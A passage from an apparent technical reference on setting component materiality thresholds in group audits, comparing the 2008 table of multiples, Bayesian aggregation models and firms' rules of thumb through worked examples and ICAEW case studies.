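A failed component contains an error of at least its threshold, but the model assumes the error equals the threshold. With thresholds of £500,000, two failures therefore total £1 million, which is acceptable under the model. Two errors of £510,000 would exceed group materiality, and the chance of two or more failures is 2.26%, which was too high under the model. A single component with an undetected error of £1 million would reach group materiality on its own, and the chance that at least one component fails is 23%.

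But the model also leaves out the fact that large errors are easier to find. An auditor who tests 120 items from a £20 million balance has about a 5% chance of missing £500,000 of fictitious items, but only a 0.2% chance of missing £1 million. So the 23% is far too high an estimate of the risk from one large error.

More basically, the model leaves out errors below the threshold. It records no failures in the earlier example of five £250,000 overstatements. Glover and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

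How much it matters depends on what the auditors would find in their samples. The next table is for a case where all five subsidiaries have the same overstatement, made up of fictitious items, and each auditor tests 120 items. An auditor who finds the error has it corrected only in the subsidiary they audit.

| Overstatement in each subsidiary | Chance that its auditor misses it | Misses that leave at least £1 million | Chance of at least that many |
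|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | 30% | 5 | 0.2% |
| £250,000 | 22% | 4 | 1.0% |
| £334,000 | 13% | 3 | 1.9% |
| £500,000 | 4.8% | 2 | 2.1% |
| £1 million | 0.2% | 1 | 1.1% |

In all these cases, the risk for the group stays at about 2% or less. The £500,000 threshold controls the smaller errors reasonably well even though the model did not include them, because a sample large enough to catch most errors of £500,000 also catches many smaller ones. This again assumes that auditors miss errors independently and recognise false items.

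The table works less well for larger groups. Suppose the £100 million is spread over 50 subsidiaries of £2 million each. The table's multiple of 6.0 gives each a threshold of £120,000 and a sample of 50 items. If every subsidiary has overstated its assets by £50,000, less than half the threshold, the total error is £2.5 million. Each auditor has a 28% chance of missing the error in their subsidiary, and 20 misses are enough to leave £1 million of error in the group accounts. The chance of at least 20 misses is about 4.8%, more than twice the risk that the model allows for the group, even though the auditors' misses are still independent.

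Glover and colleagues rely on group-level controls and communication between audit teams to cover what the model omits, but the table's only input is the number of components. A group with strong central controls therefore gets the same multiple as one with weak controls, and the auditor can adjust for the difference only by judgment. Rounding helps only where it makes the table's multiple lower than the calculated one, and no entry is low enough for a group whose components all fail together.

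The technical note also acknowledges that local audit requirements or large differences in size may force auditors to shift some of the total from one component to another. Glover and colleagues expect this to cause little trouble if the auditor keeps to the two limits and checks that the testing across all components is still enough.

### Component materiality or component performance materiality

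Glover and colleagues built the table for component materiality under the earlier standard. ICAEW's guide explains that before auditors planned their tests under that standard, either the group auditor or the component auditor also set a lower figure, component performance materiality, to leave room for undetected errors within the component. The current standard requires auditors to set component performance materiality directly.

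The 2026 slides list MACM among the ways to calculate component performance materiality, but ICAEW still tells auditors to multiply by group materiality. In the running example, this makes £500,000 the working figure for each subsidiary. An auditor following the older sequence would have treated £500,000 as component materiality and then reduced it to get the working figure. A 25% reduction, the same as the one from group materiality of £1 million to group performance materiality of £750,000, would give £375,000. Each subsidiary would then need 160 items instead of 120, and the group 800 instead of 600.

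The reduction matters because a real subsidiary has more than one balance, and the model's 5% risk covers all the undetected error in a component. If an auditor tests customer debts, inventory and unpaid bills separately, each to £500,000, a £200,000 error in each could go undetected and leave the subsidiary misstated by £600,000. The chance that the subsidiary's total error exceeds its threshold may then be higher than the 5% used to calculate the multiple.

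For a group of two equal components, using the table in this way can breach the current standard. The multiple of 1.5 gives each component £750,000, which equals group performance materiality in the example, but the standard requires a lower figure.

Auditors can avoid the problem by applying the multiple to group performance materiality instead. Each component would then get £562,500 if there are two, or £375,000 if there are five. This restores the missing margin, but the multiple still comes from a model that counts independent failures. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* describes setting the component figure as "not a simple mechanical calculation", and the table does not reflect the errors auditors expect at each component.

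## Bayesian models of assurance across a whole group

Stewart and Kinney built a model that includes factors the 2008 table leaves out, such as the strength of a group's controls and the errors its auditors expect. Stewart, a Deloitte partner until 2009 according to Rutgers Business School's *Trevor R. Stewart*, also wrote a doctoral thesis at VU Amsterdam that applies a Bayesian model of assurance to choosing component thresholds.

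The group auditor combines what they already know about likely errors with the evidence from each component to get a probability distribution for the total undetected error in the group. They then look for the cheapest set of component thresholds that keeps the risk of a material total acceptably low. The worked examples below are this reference's own and are much simpler than the published model.

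### From prior knowledge to a probability

Stewart and Kinney extended the audit risk model, which auditors use for a single component, to several components at once. In the model's simplest form, the auditor multiplies the chance that a material error exists before the audit by the chance that the tests miss it. In an earlier example, a subsidiary had a 20% chance of a £1 million error and the auditor had a 5% chance of missing it, which left a risk of 1%.

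That 1% is the risk before anyone has done the tests. Suppose 20 of 100 such subsidiaries have the error and the tests miss it in one of them. Then 81 subsidiaries get a clean result and one of the 81 is wrong, so the risk after a clean result is 1.2%. The difference is small here but grows when errors are common. If 90 of the 100 subsidiaries have the error, the tests miss it in 4.5 on average, and a clean result is wrong 31% of the time, compared with the 4.5% that multiplication gives.

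Woodhead (1992), in *Audit Risk Modelling*, contrasted the multiplicative model, familiar in the United States and Britain, with a Canadian model that calculates risk after the test results are known. The Canadian model is Bayesian and uses the results to update a prior, the auditor's belief before testing, to a posterior.

A prior can also give a probability to every possible size of error, whereas the simple model only distinguishes material from immaterial. The group auditor can then add up errors that are below every component's threshold. The binomial model behind the 2008 table leaves these errors out.

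### Five clean tests in the running example

Take one of the five subsidiaries, with a balance of £20 million and a threshold T. Its auditor tests 3 × £20 million ÷ T items and finds nothing wrong. If the balance contains an overstatement of x, made up of fictitious items, the chance that the auditor misses it is approximately

e^(−3x ÷ T)

An auditor with no prior assurance treats every size of overstatement as equally likely before the test. The posterior then has the same shape as this formula and is an exponential distribution with a mean of one third of the threshold. Small errors are the most likely, and the error has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

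If the five subsidiaries' errors are independent, the chance that their total exceeds group materiality M is

e^(−a) × (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + a⁴/24), where a = 3M ÷ T

| Threshold at each subsidiary | Aggregate multiple | Items tested across the group | Average total error | Chance that the total exceeds £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 5 | 300 | £1.67 million | 82% |
| £500,000 (the 2008 table) | 2.5 | 600 | £833,000 | 29% |
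| £400,000 | 2 | 750 | £667,000 | 13% |
| £328,000 | 1.6 | 915 | £546,000 | 5% |
| £200,000 | 1 | 1,500 | £333,000 | 0.1% |

To hold the group's risk to 5%, the auditor needs thresholds of about 33% of group materiality. If one of the 915 sampled items then turned out to be fictitious, the risk would rise from 5% to about 11%, and the auditor would need to test more.

The 29% for the 2008 table and the risk of about 2% or less in the previous section are based on the same £500,000 thresholds but measure different probabilities. The 2% is the chance that auditors miss errors of a stated size, assuming those errors exist. The 29% is the chance that errors exist, given that the auditors found none and began with no assurance. Derks (2023), in *Bayesian Benefits for Auditing*, argues that auditors want the second kind of probability, because auditing standards require them to be reasonably sure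 about the accounts themselves. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (2025) goes further, arguing that the frequentist methods auditors often use, which give the first kind, cannot supply the statistical evidence the standards require.

But the 29% depends on a very pessimistic prior. If every overstatement from zero to £20 million is equally likely, then before any testing there is a 95% chance that a given subsidiary's error exceeds £1 million, and few auditors would accept a client that risky.

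The exponential model also raises the aggregate multiple much less for groups with many components than the square-root rule does. After clean tests, the average remaining error is a third of each component's threshold, and because all the errors are overstatements, they never cancel. An aggregate multiple of 3 would therefore make the average total error equal to group materiality. With no prior assurance and a 5% risk for the group, the multiple is 1.9 for 10 components, 2.2 for 20 and 2.4 for 50, and it never reaches 3. The 2008 table allows 3.5, 4.5 and 6.0 for the same numbers of components.

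The arithmetic is simple with five equal components. For unequal components, or samples that contain errors, the auditor can use an approximation described in Stewart's thesis. It replaces the combined distribution with a single standard curve, calculated from the separate posteriors.

### The cheapest set of thresholds

Many sets of thresholds can leave the group with the same risk. Stewart and Kinney call the range of these sets an efficient materiality frontier, and they use their model to find the best set on it.

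The idea is easiest to see with two unequal subsidiaries. Suppose the £100 million group consists of one subsidiary with £80 million and one with £20 million. Under the exponential model, each of these pairs of thresholds leaves a 5% chance that the total error exceeds £1 million:

| Threshold, large subsidiary | Threshold, small subsidiary | Items tested |
|---|---|---|
| £632,000 | £632,000 | 474 |
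| £750,000 | £500,000 | 440 |
| £833,000 | £381,000 | 446 |
| £909,000 | £238,000 | 516 |

The large subsidiary should have the higher threshold because lowering its threshold adds more items to the sample than an equal reduction at the small subsidiary. But if the large subsidiary's threshold is set too high, the small subsidiary's has to fall so far that it adds more items than the large one removes. The minimum is about 438 items, at thresholds of roughly £779,000 and £462,000. The total changes little near that point, so an auditor who gets the balance approximately right tests very few extra items.

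The model also allows for limits the group auditor does not choose. Suppose local law requires an audit of the small subsidiary to a threshold of £238,000. Its auditor will test 252 items whatever the group auditor decides. The group auditor can then raise the large subsidiary's threshold from £750,000 to £909,000 and test 264 items there instead of 320. The group's total of 516 is higher than the minimum, but the law would have required 252 of those tests anyway.

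### What group-level controls are worth

One example of a group-level control is a monthly review in which the parent's finance team checks every subsidiary's results and investigates figures that look wrong. Based on their numerical results, Stewart and Kinney suggest that such controls, together with structured subgroups of components, are central to an efficient group audit.

The running example shows why. Suppose the finance team's review has found nothing wrong this year, and the group auditor has tested the review and can estimate the chance that it misses a total error of £1 million. Suppose also that this chance falls exponentially as the total error grows, and that the review and the component auditors miss errors independently. The group auditor still wants a 5% risk for the group.

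| Chance that the review misses £1 million | Threshold at each subsidiary | Aggregate multiple | Items tested across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £328,000 | 1.6 | 915 |
| 50% | £355,000 | 1.8 | 846 |
| 20% | £398,000 | 2.0 | 754 |
| 5% | £487,000 | 2.4 | 616 |
| 1% | £660,000 | 3.3 | 455 |

The £400,000 thresholds from earlier in the example are therefore reasonable if the review would catch a £1 million total about 80% of the time. A review that would catch it 95% of the time replaces about 300 component tests, or 60 at each of the five subsidiaries, because it covers all of them at once. The auditor has to subtract the work of testing the review itself from this saving, but that work need not grow in proportion to the number of subsidiaries.

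A weak review reduces testing only slightly. One that catches half of all £1 million totals removes just 69 items, or 8% of the testing.

The calculation also assumes that the review responds to the group's total error, but many reviews look at subsidiaries one at a time. If the finance team investigates only differences of more than £300,000 from a subsidiary's budget, it may catch a £1 million error in one subsidiary but miss errors of £200,000 in each of five. An auditor who judged the review by its record with large single errors would overestimate how well it protects against aggregation risk.

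Relying on the review is also risky if managers can override it. With thresholds of £487,000, the calculated risk is 5% if the review works as expected and 26% if it doesn't work at all.

An auditor can also save work by treating similar subsidiaries as one population. Suppose three of the five subsidiaries share a system and managers, and together form a population of £60 million. With no prior assurance about this subgroup or the other two subsidiaries, and the same sampling rate throughout, the auditor needs 630 items instead of 915. A review that misses a £1 million misstatement only 5% of the time reduces this to about 330, close to the 300 needed to test the whole group as one population.

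### Sharing evidence between similar subsidiaries

The large effect of pooling comes from the auditor's assumption about how the subsidiaries are related. Suppose the component auditors test 60 items at each of the five subsidiaries and find no errors in any of the 300. If the group auditor treats the subsidiaries as unrelated and starts with no assurance about any of them, the chance that the total error exceeds £1 million is 82%. If the auditor assumes that they all have the same error rate and starts with no assurance about that rate, the same test results give a chance of 5%.

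The five separate priors together strongly favour a large total, even though they look neutral. Before any testing, a total under £2 million is 32 times as likely as one under £1 million with these priors, but only twice as likely with one prior for the shared rate.

The Dutch article on Bayesian sampling *Een Bayesiaanse blik op gestratificeerde steekproeven heeft voordelen voor de auditor* (Derks, de Swart and Wetzels, 2022) describes this problem for audits that divide a population into parts. If the auditor gives each part a flat prior and adds up the results, the uncertainty from all the priors accumulates. With many parts, the estimate for the whole becomes very conservative. The article notes that the opposite assumption, that all parts have the same error rate, is also a strong one.

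Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which estimates each subsidiary's error rate and the group's rate together. The data help determine how much the subsidiaries have in common. Suppose one subsidiary has three fictitious items in a sample of 60, and the other four have none. Estimating each subsidiary separately gives an error rate of 5%, or £1 million, for the first and zero for the others. Full pooling gives 1%, or £200,000, for each. A hierarchical model gives estimates between these extremes. The model can also include other facts about the subsidiaries, such as revenue or number of employees, if these are related to the error rate.

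Bayesian models for auditing organisations with many sites date back to at least 2002. *A hierarchical Bayes model for multilocation auditing* (Laws and O'Hagan, 2002) uses a hierarchical model to combine substantial prior information with small samples of transactions from different sites.

In *Increasing Efficiency in Stratified Audit Sampling via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling*, Derks, Mensink, de Swart and colleagues (2026) found that hierarchical models reduced sample sizes by 70% to 90% compared with current methods across many situations. Reductions of this size are plausible when the parts are very similar. In the running example, replacing separate flat priors with a single one cuts the sample from 915 to 300, a reduction of 67%. The same change would cut the sample by 81% with 10 subsidiaries and 89% with 20. But these figures assume identical error rates, and an auditor whose subsidiaries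 differ widely should expect a smaller reduction.

A hierarchical model can also make an unusually bad subsidiary look better than it is, because it pulls every estimate towards the group's average. This may be acceptable for an opinion on the group as a whole, since the estimates for the other subsidiaries move the other way. It matters more if the group auditor uses the estimates to decide which subsidiaries need more work.

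Similarity between subsidiaries reduces the testing needed in this model, whereas correlation between the errors left after the audit increased it in the earlier formula. A clean sample at one subsidiary is also evidence about the others if they have similar error rates and the auditors recognise the errors they see. But if the auditors share a blind spot, pooling their clean samples only makes the group auditor more confident in a wrong conclusion.

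### Choosing how many components to audit

Thresholds matter only at the components that someone audits. If a retailer has hundreds of branches, auditors may be unable to visit them all, and auditing only a few of the largest may leave too much of the business untested. *Managing group audit risk in a multicomponent audit setting* (Graham, Bedard and Dutta, 2017) sets out a step-by-step method for finding the minimum number of component audits needed to support an opinion on the group. The method covers both the risk from unaudited components and the risk that tests miss an error at audited ones. It allows for components with different risks, and it combines the auditor's judgment and experience with basic statistics.

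A simplified example shows how the two risks combine. Suppose the group's £100 million is spread over 50 similar branches. The auditor believes no branch could have an error above £100,000, so at least ten branches would have to be wrong for the total to reach £1 million. If exactly ten are wrong and the auditor picks branches at random, checking 12 is enough to keep the chance of missing all ten below 5%. This assumes the auditor always finds an error at a branch that has one. If there is a 10% chance of missing it, the auditor needs to check 14.

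The number of branches the auditor must visit is far more sensitive to the assumed size of the largest error. If a single branch could be wrong by £500,000, two bad branches could add up to £1 million, and the auditor would have to visit 39 of the 50 to keep the chance of missing both below 5%, even with perfect tests. An auditor who sampled 12 branches would miss both 57% of the time. Assuming that no branch could be wrong by more than £100,000 therefore saves 27 branch audits, and the auditor needs good evidence for that assumption, such as the branches' size or limits on what local managers can approve.

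Random selection is a sensible starting point only for branches that seem equally risky. If the auditor already knows that a branch has weak controls or unusual transactions, visiting it is more useful than giving it the same chance of selection as the others.

Graham, Bedard and Dutta argue for their method partly on the grounds that it makes auditors document such assumptions. Their 2018 summary in *Current Issues in Auditing* explains that auditors who use the model have to write down the judgments behind how many components they choose and how much work they do at each. A reviewer can then disagree with a particular assumption, such as the £100,000 limit.

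### Stated priors and hidden ones

The main objection to all these models is that the prior is subjective. Two competent auditors could look at the same monthly review, and one could estimate that it would catch 50% of £1 million totals while the other estimated 95%. The first would set thresholds of £355,000 and the second £487,000. Either figure looks more exact than the judgment behind it, and an auditor who wanted to do less work could choose the prior that justified a smaller sample.

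Supporters can reply that auditors who use a rule of thumb also make assumptions about likely errors, but don't write them down. The exponential model can make the assumptions behind the 2008 table explicit. The next table shows how sure the auditor would have to be, before any testing, that each component's error is within its threshold. It assumes equal, independent components, an exponential prior and a 5% risk for the group.

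| Components | Threshold in the 2008 table, for group materiality of £1 million | Confidence needed before testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £750,000 | 43% |
| 5 | £500,000 | 79% |
| 10 | £350,000 | 92% |
| 20 | £225,000 | 96% |
| 50 | £120,000 | 99% |

For a well-run group of five subsidiaries, 79% confidence may be reasonable, but for 50 subsidiaries the auditor would have to be almost certain about each one before starting. Users of the table need stronger prior assurance as the number of components grows, but the table does not state this. They would need even more assurance at the 2% group risk for which the table was built.

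This is a good answer to the charge that Bayesian models are unusually subjective, but not to the charge of false precision, because writing down a prior does not make it accurate. The exponential prior is a convenient choice, and it makes very large errors extremely unlikely. Suppose there is a 3% chance that managers have hidden a £1 million fraud so well that neither the controls nor the auditors could detect it. The group's risk then cannot fall below 3% at any threshold, and a model that leaves out this possibility will understate the risk.

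An auditor can partly guard against this by calculating the thresholds under several priors. In the running example, the threshold is £328,000 with no review and £660,000 with a review that catches 99% of £1 million totals. That range is wide, but the standards would permit a wider one, from £150,000 or less to £740,000. The auditor can also compare the prior with the errors found in earlier audits. If last year's tests found £300,000 of errors at a subsidiary where the auditor had expected £50,000, this year's prior should be less favourable.

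Audit firms have nonetheless made little use of Bayesian methods, although researchers had expected them to do so. Kinney wrote in 1984 that auditors in the field had enough computing power for sophisticated planning, so researchers could no longer dismiss the methods as impractical. Stewart's explanation nearly three decades later, in a thesis that Derks quotes, was that firms had cut back basic auditing research while they developed new services, and universities then did less research and teaching on quantitative methods. Auditors also found the methods hard to combine with professional judgment, and firms doubted that training people to use them was worth the cost.

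Derks argues that this was still broadly true in 2023, and that wider use would require a clear case for the methods, easy-to-use tools, and free software. Software can do the arithmetic, but a group auditor would still have to estimate how often the parent's review misses errors and explain that estimate to an inspector.

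## The rules of thumb firms use to set component thresholds

Audit firms have made little use of Bayesian models, so group auditors need simpler ways to choose component thresholds. ICAEW's 2026 webinar slides and 2017 guide describe several. The next table applies them to the running example's five equal subsidiaries, with group materiality of £1 million and group performance materiality of £750,000.

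| Method | Threshold at each subsidiary | What it assumes about how errors combine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | £150,000 | Every error is at its limit and in the same direction |
| Share by size | £150,000, because the subsidiaries are equal | The same |
| Fixed percentage (80%) | £600,000 | Nothing explicit |
| Cap on the sum (2.5 times group materiality) | £500,000 | Depends on the cap, but usually that errors are independent |
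| The subsidiary's own statutory audit | Whatever the local auditor uses | Nothing |
| Judgement from risk factors | £400,000, for example | The auditor's own view, often unstated |

The 2008 table of multiples is one way to set the cap.

### Dividing the group figure

Dividing group performance materiality equally among components protects the group even in the worst case, but it has the same drawback as the £200,000 thresholds examined earlier. The five auditors would have to test 2,000 items, compared with 750 for thresholds of £400,000. ICAEW's slides say the method leads to over-auditing and "isn't logical".

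Part of the problem is that equal division ignores size. ICAEW's first case study, the Lime Group, has four British companies. Lime Trading, a citrus fruit wholesaler, has revenue of £12 million, and Zest Imports has revenue of £2 million. Citrus Properties has rental income of only £458,000 but owns a property portfolio and has net assets of £18 million. Lime Holdings does not trade, and its only assets are £396,000 of shares in the other companies, which drop out of the consolidated accounts. Group performance materiality is £217,500, so equal division would give each company a threshold of £54,375.

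Sharing the figure by size avoids this, but the auditor has to choose a measure of size. For Lime, the choice changes everything:

| Company | Threshold if shared by revenue | Threshold if shared by net assets |
|---|---|---|
| Lime Trading | £180,500 | £36,000 |
| Zest Imports | £30,100 | £6,300 |
| Citrus Properties | £6,900 | £175,200 |

Lime Trading's auditor would test five times as many items under the second measure as under the first. Both sets of thresholds total £217,500, so both rest on the same worst-case assumption as equal division.

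The 2017 guide describes a looser version, where thresholds rise with component size but their sum has no limit. A component that makes up half the group could then have a threshold above half of group materiality. This avoids the over-auditing, but the auditor no longer knows how much error the thresholds allow in total.

### A fixed percentage of the group figure

ICAEW's solution for Lime sets group materiality at 2% of group revenue, or £290,000. Group performance materiality is 75% of that, or £217,500. The base level for a component is 80% of group performance materiality, or £174,000.

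Lime Trading and Zest Imports get the base level. Lime Holdings and Citrus Properties get the full £217,500, because the slides treat them as adding no further aggregation risk. This is easy to accept for Lime Holdings, since almost all its figures disappear on consolidation, but for Citrus it depends on the balance. CPA Canada's *A Guide to Audits of Group Financial Statements and CAS 600* (2023), which explains the Canadian version of the international standard, says the component figure must be below group performance materiality where a balance is split across components. Only Citrus holds investment properties, so its auditor can test them to £217,500, but cash, tax and running costs need a lower figure because the other companies are likely to have them too.

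The base level is also too high for Zest Imports. Its annual profit is £120,000, so all of it could be fictitious and the error would still be below the £174,000 threshold. An auditor testing Zest's revenue to that threshold would check 35 items and, as with the very small component described earlier, would be unlikely to find anything. The case study avoids this problem because Zest's own audit uses a working figure of £40,000, which requires checking 150 items.

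A more serious weakness appears in larger groups, because every component gets 60% of group materiality (80% of 75%) regardless of how many components there are. The next table spreads the running example's £100 million equally over different numbers of subsidiaries.

| Subsidiaries | Sum of thresholds ÷ group materiality, at 60% each | Multiple in the 2008 table | Items tested, at 60% each | Items tested, under the 2008 table |
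|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 500 | 400 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 500 | 600 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 500 | 860 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 500 | 1,340 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 500 | 2,500 |

Under the fixed percentage, the auditors test 500 items in total whether the group has two subsidiaries or 50. With 50 subsidiaries, each auditor tests only ten items.

Suppose each of ten subsidiaries has overstated its £10 million balance by £200,000 through fictitious items. An auditor who tests 50 items at one subsidiary has a 36% chance of missing the error. If each auditor who finds the error has only that subsidiary's accounts corrected, there is a 28% chance that at least £1 million of overstatement remains in the group accounts. With the 2008 table's thresholds of £350,000, that chance is about 2%.

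The percentage would have to fall as the number of components grows. If errors are independent and average zero, and the auditor wants the total to stay within group performance materiality, each of n equal components can have a threshold of 1/√n of that figure. This is 50% for four components, 32% for ten and 14% for 50. A base level of 80% is too high under these assumptions for any group with two or more equal components. A firm could keep the convenience of a percentage by giving its staff a scale like this one instead of a single number.

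Auditors can also go wrong by applying one percentage to another. ICAEW's 2017 guide gives an example from the two-step method of the earlier standard. Group performance materiality is 80% of group materiality. One component's materiality is 90% of group materiality, and its performance materiality is 90% of that. Each step looks cautious, but the component's performance materiality comes to 81% of group materiality, which is higher than the group's 80%. Auditors who calculate the component figure directly from group performance materiality, as in the Lime example, avoid this mistake as long as the percentage is below 100%. A firm that still works in two steps has to check that the component's figure is below the group's.

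### Borrowing the threshold from a subsidiary's own audit

When a subsidiary has its own statutory audit, the group auditor can avoid duplicate work by accepting the local auditor's threshold. But the local auditor did not consider how the subsidiary's errors might combine with errors elsewhere in the group, so this method is safe only if the local threshold happens to be low enough.

It often is, but in the Lime Group two of the four local figures are too high:

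| Company | Working figure for the group audit | Working figure in its own audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lime Holdings | £217,500 | £8,000 |
| Lime Trading | £174,000 | £180,000 |
| Zest Imports | £174,000 | £40,000 |
| Citrus Properties | £217,500 | £288,000 |

The gap at Lime Trading hardly matters, since its auditor would need to test about seven more items on top of 200. At Citrus the local figure is almost as high as group materiality. The cause is a difference in benchmarks: the group's materiality is 2% of revenue, while Citrus's is 2% of its much larger net assets. (The percentages on the slides give £270,000 for Citrus, not £288,000, but that is also too high.)

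Losses elsewhere in a group can produce the same result. Suppose one subsidiary earns £10 million and another loses £8 million, and both the group auditor and the local auditors set materiality at 5% of profit. The profitable subsidiary's own materiality is £500,000, but the group's is only £100,000. ICAEW's 2017 guide says component materiality must be lower than group materiality, so the auditor cannot simply cap the subsidiary's at £100,000.

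The guide's longest example shows group auditors comparing the two kinds of threshold. The group has ten components and group materiality of £200,000, and seven components are in scope. Four of the seven have statutory audits:

| Component | Group auditor's figure | Statutory figure | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | £130,000 | £150,000 | £130,000 |
| C | £90,000 | £75,000 | £75,000 |
| F | £40,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
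| I | £30,000 | £25,000 | £25,000 |

The group auditors accept the statutory figure wherever it is lower. For the other three components, A, D and E, they set £150,000, £80,000 and £90,000 by judgement. The seven thresholds add up to £580,000, or 290% of group materiality. Without the lower statutory figures, the total would have been £610,000.

Even a full set of statutory audits leaves gaps. According to the 2026 slides, local auditors may miss risks that affect the whole group, and someone still has to audit the consolidation. For example, an error in removing sales between subsidiaries may not appear in any subsidiary's own accounts.

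A statutory threshold can be higher than group materiality and still be acceptable if the group owns only part of the company and does not control it. In the guide's example, a group with materiality of £100,000 owns 30% of a much larger company, whose auditors use a threshold of £150,000. The group auditor compares 30% of that threshold, £45,000, with the group's £100,000.

The adjustment works differently for a subsidiary the group controls but only partly owns. The parent includes all of the subsidiary's sales and assets in the consolidated accounts and shows the outside owners' share separately. A £100,000 error in the sales of a 60%-owned subsidiary is therefore a £100,000 error in group sales.

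### A cap on the sum of the thresholds

In the guide's second version of this group, the capped example mentioned earlier, the seven thresholds can total at most £600,000, which is three times group materiality. The next table compares the two versions.

| Component | Share of group net assets | Threshold without a cap | Threshold with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | £150,000 | £184,000 |
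| B | 20% | £130,000 | £138,000 |
| C | 10% | £75,000 | £75,000 |
| D | 10% | £80,000 | £60,000 |
| E | 10% | £90,000 | £80,000 |
| F | 5% | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| I | 3% | £25,000 | £24,000 |
| Total | 88% | £580,000 | £591,000 |

The total went up because the auditors treated £600,000 as an amount to distribute and used nearly all of it, even though the original thresholds already met the cap. Most of the increase went to A, where the auditors now need to sample about 18% fewer items. Yet A is the group's main trading company, carries out activities that no other component does, and runs a bespoke computer system, all of which are reasons for caution. The thresholds for A and B now add up to 1.6 times group materiality, up from 1.4 times before the cap and above the 1.5 times that the 2008 table allows for two components.

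A's new threshold also leaves little room for group materiality to fall during the audit. The guide says it limited A to 90% of group materiality, but £184,000 is 92%, so a fall of more than 8% would put A's threshold above group materiality. ICAEW suggests setting component figures somewhat conservatively when group materiality is based on forecasts, because the final results may be lower.

For seven components, a cap of three is slightly higher than the 2.6 that the square-root rule gives for independent errors that average zero. If the correlation between components were 0.1, the rule would give 2.1, or about £418,000 in total. The cap also doesn't account for the three components outside the scope of the audit, which hold 12% of the group's net assets. The same guide says aggregation risk is greater when some components are unaudited.

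The threshold also depends on how the auditor chooses to define components, as BDO, an international network of accounting firms, pointed out in a 2020 letter to the IAASB. One audit team might see a business as having no separate components and test everything to group performance materiality, while another might divide the same business into several components and have to use a lower figure. BDO asked for more guidance on such cases.

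### Judgement from risk factors

The last method starts from what the auditor knows about each component. Besides the risk factors already described, ICAEW's slides list a newly acquired component and a changed business model as reasons for a lower threshold. CPA Canada adds differences in accounting rules between components, and says aggregation risk also tends to rise with the number of component auditors and countries involved.

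Auditors can use these lists to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, but not by how much. The 2014 Journal of Accountancy article on qualitative factors has the same limitation.

ICAEW's second case study combines the method with a fixed percentage. Group materiality for the Cherry Group, which develops and sells financial software, is 5% of pre-tax profit, or £590,000. Group performance materiality is 85% of that, or £501,500, and the base level for components is 70% of £501,500, or £351,050.

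| Company | Role | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry UK | Non-trading parent | £501,500 |
| Morello | British trading company | £351,050 |
| Maraschino | American distributor | £351,050 |
| Blossom | South-East Asian distributor | £351,050 |
| Clafoutis | French research and development company | £250,000 |

The auditors lower the figure for Clafoutis because they consider its business riskier. The 29% reduction increases the number of sampled items by about 40%, but the slides give no reason to prefer £250,000 to £200,000 or £300,000.

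The ten-component group shows how much such adjustments can vary. D and E each hold 10% of net assets. E has belonged to the group for more than five years, while D is a new subsidiary that has expanded rapidly and changed computer systems during the year. D's threshold is 11% below E's in the first version of the example and 25% below in the second, although the facts about both companies are unchanged.

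Risk factors can also conflict. CPA Canada gives the example of a component involved in a prominent lawsuit. Because the lawsuit affects only one component, there is little aggregation risk, and a threshold close to group performance materiality may be appropriate. But the publicity may make readers sensitive to smaller errors, and CPA Canada tells auditors to set a lower threshold for such items. The auditor has to decide which factor matters more for each balance.

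Cherry's auditors also use judgement to decide where they can avoid separate thresholds. Morello, Maraschino and Blossom process their sales on one central system, and the auditors consider the risks similar at all three. They therefore treat the three companies' orders as a single population and select a random sample that covers each company roughly in proportion to its sales volume. They trace each sampled order from the original document to the sales system and then to the accounting records.

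The auditors need 30% fewer items if they test this population to group performance materiality, £501,500, instead of £351,050. If they sample from customers' orders, they can find sales that the companies failed to record, which a sample of recorded sales would miss. But a sample of orders would never include an invented sale with no order behind it, so the auditors need a different test for fictitious revenue.

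### Formulas as a check on judgement

Auditors disagree about whether a formula improves these decisions or replaces them. The case for formulas is that two teams with the same facts get the same answer, and a partner who wants to save time cannot quietly raise a threshold. Demand for more definite guidance is also strong. ICAEW told the IAASB in 2020 that it expected group auditors to find the component figure challenging to apply, and it encouraged the board to consider worked examples.

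The argument against rules of thumb is that people stop thinking once they have a number. ICAEW's slides list component thresholds "set mechanically" among the recurring criticisms from British regulators and professional bodies. According to its 2017 guide, regulators often find a similar habit with overall materiality, with auditors using the top of their firm's permitted range without considering whether it fits the company. ICAEW's *Auditing groups* (2025) warns that firms may respond to the revised standard by replacing their old size cut-offs for selecting components with new percentages.

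The 2025 article says that auditors setting thresholds can consider risk factors in place of standard percentages or alongside them, and should explain any departure from their firm's usual method. *Exposure Draft ISA 600 (Revised), Special Considerations* (2020), the FRC's comments on the draft standard, similarly recommended that auditors document the basis for each component figure. A written reason lets a reviewer challenge the judgement, but the staff who write it need to understand aggregation risk. In ICAEW's *Group auditing*, Jez Williams, a trainer who also presented the 2026 webinar, says ICAEW's new guidance has been slow to reach front-line audit staff.

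The stronger argument for a formula is that judging components one at a time does not show how much error the thresholds allow in total. ICAEW's slides present the 2008 table and the risk-factor method as alternatives, and do not compare the case studies with the table. Lime's four thresholds add up to 2.7 times group materiality, above the table's 2.0, and Cherry's five add up to 3.1 times, above the table's 2.5.

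Leaving out the two parent companies, whose figures almost all disappear on consolidation, brings Lime's total down to 1.95 times group materiality, just within the table's limit of 2.0 for three components. The total for Cherry's remaining four companies is still 2.2 times, above the limit of 2.0. Its auditors might be able to defend the excess because the pooled sales test removes some of the aggregation risk. Otherwise they could keep Clafoutis at £250,000 and reduce the other three thresholds from £351,050 to £310,000.

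## What inspections, published audit reports and experiments show

The methods for setting component thresholds allow very different totals, so it matters which methods firms give their auditors and how carefully the auditors use them. For the *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), FRC inspectors compared the guidance of eight British firms, including the four largest, and read working papers from 32 audits with year ends between March 2016 and January 2017. All 32 companies were public interest entities, a category that mainly covers listed companies, banks and insurers.

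### What eight firms told their auditors

The FRC published each firm's permitted ranges under a letter instead of a name. The group materiality percentages in this table apply to public interest entities whose auditors base materiality on pre-tax profit.

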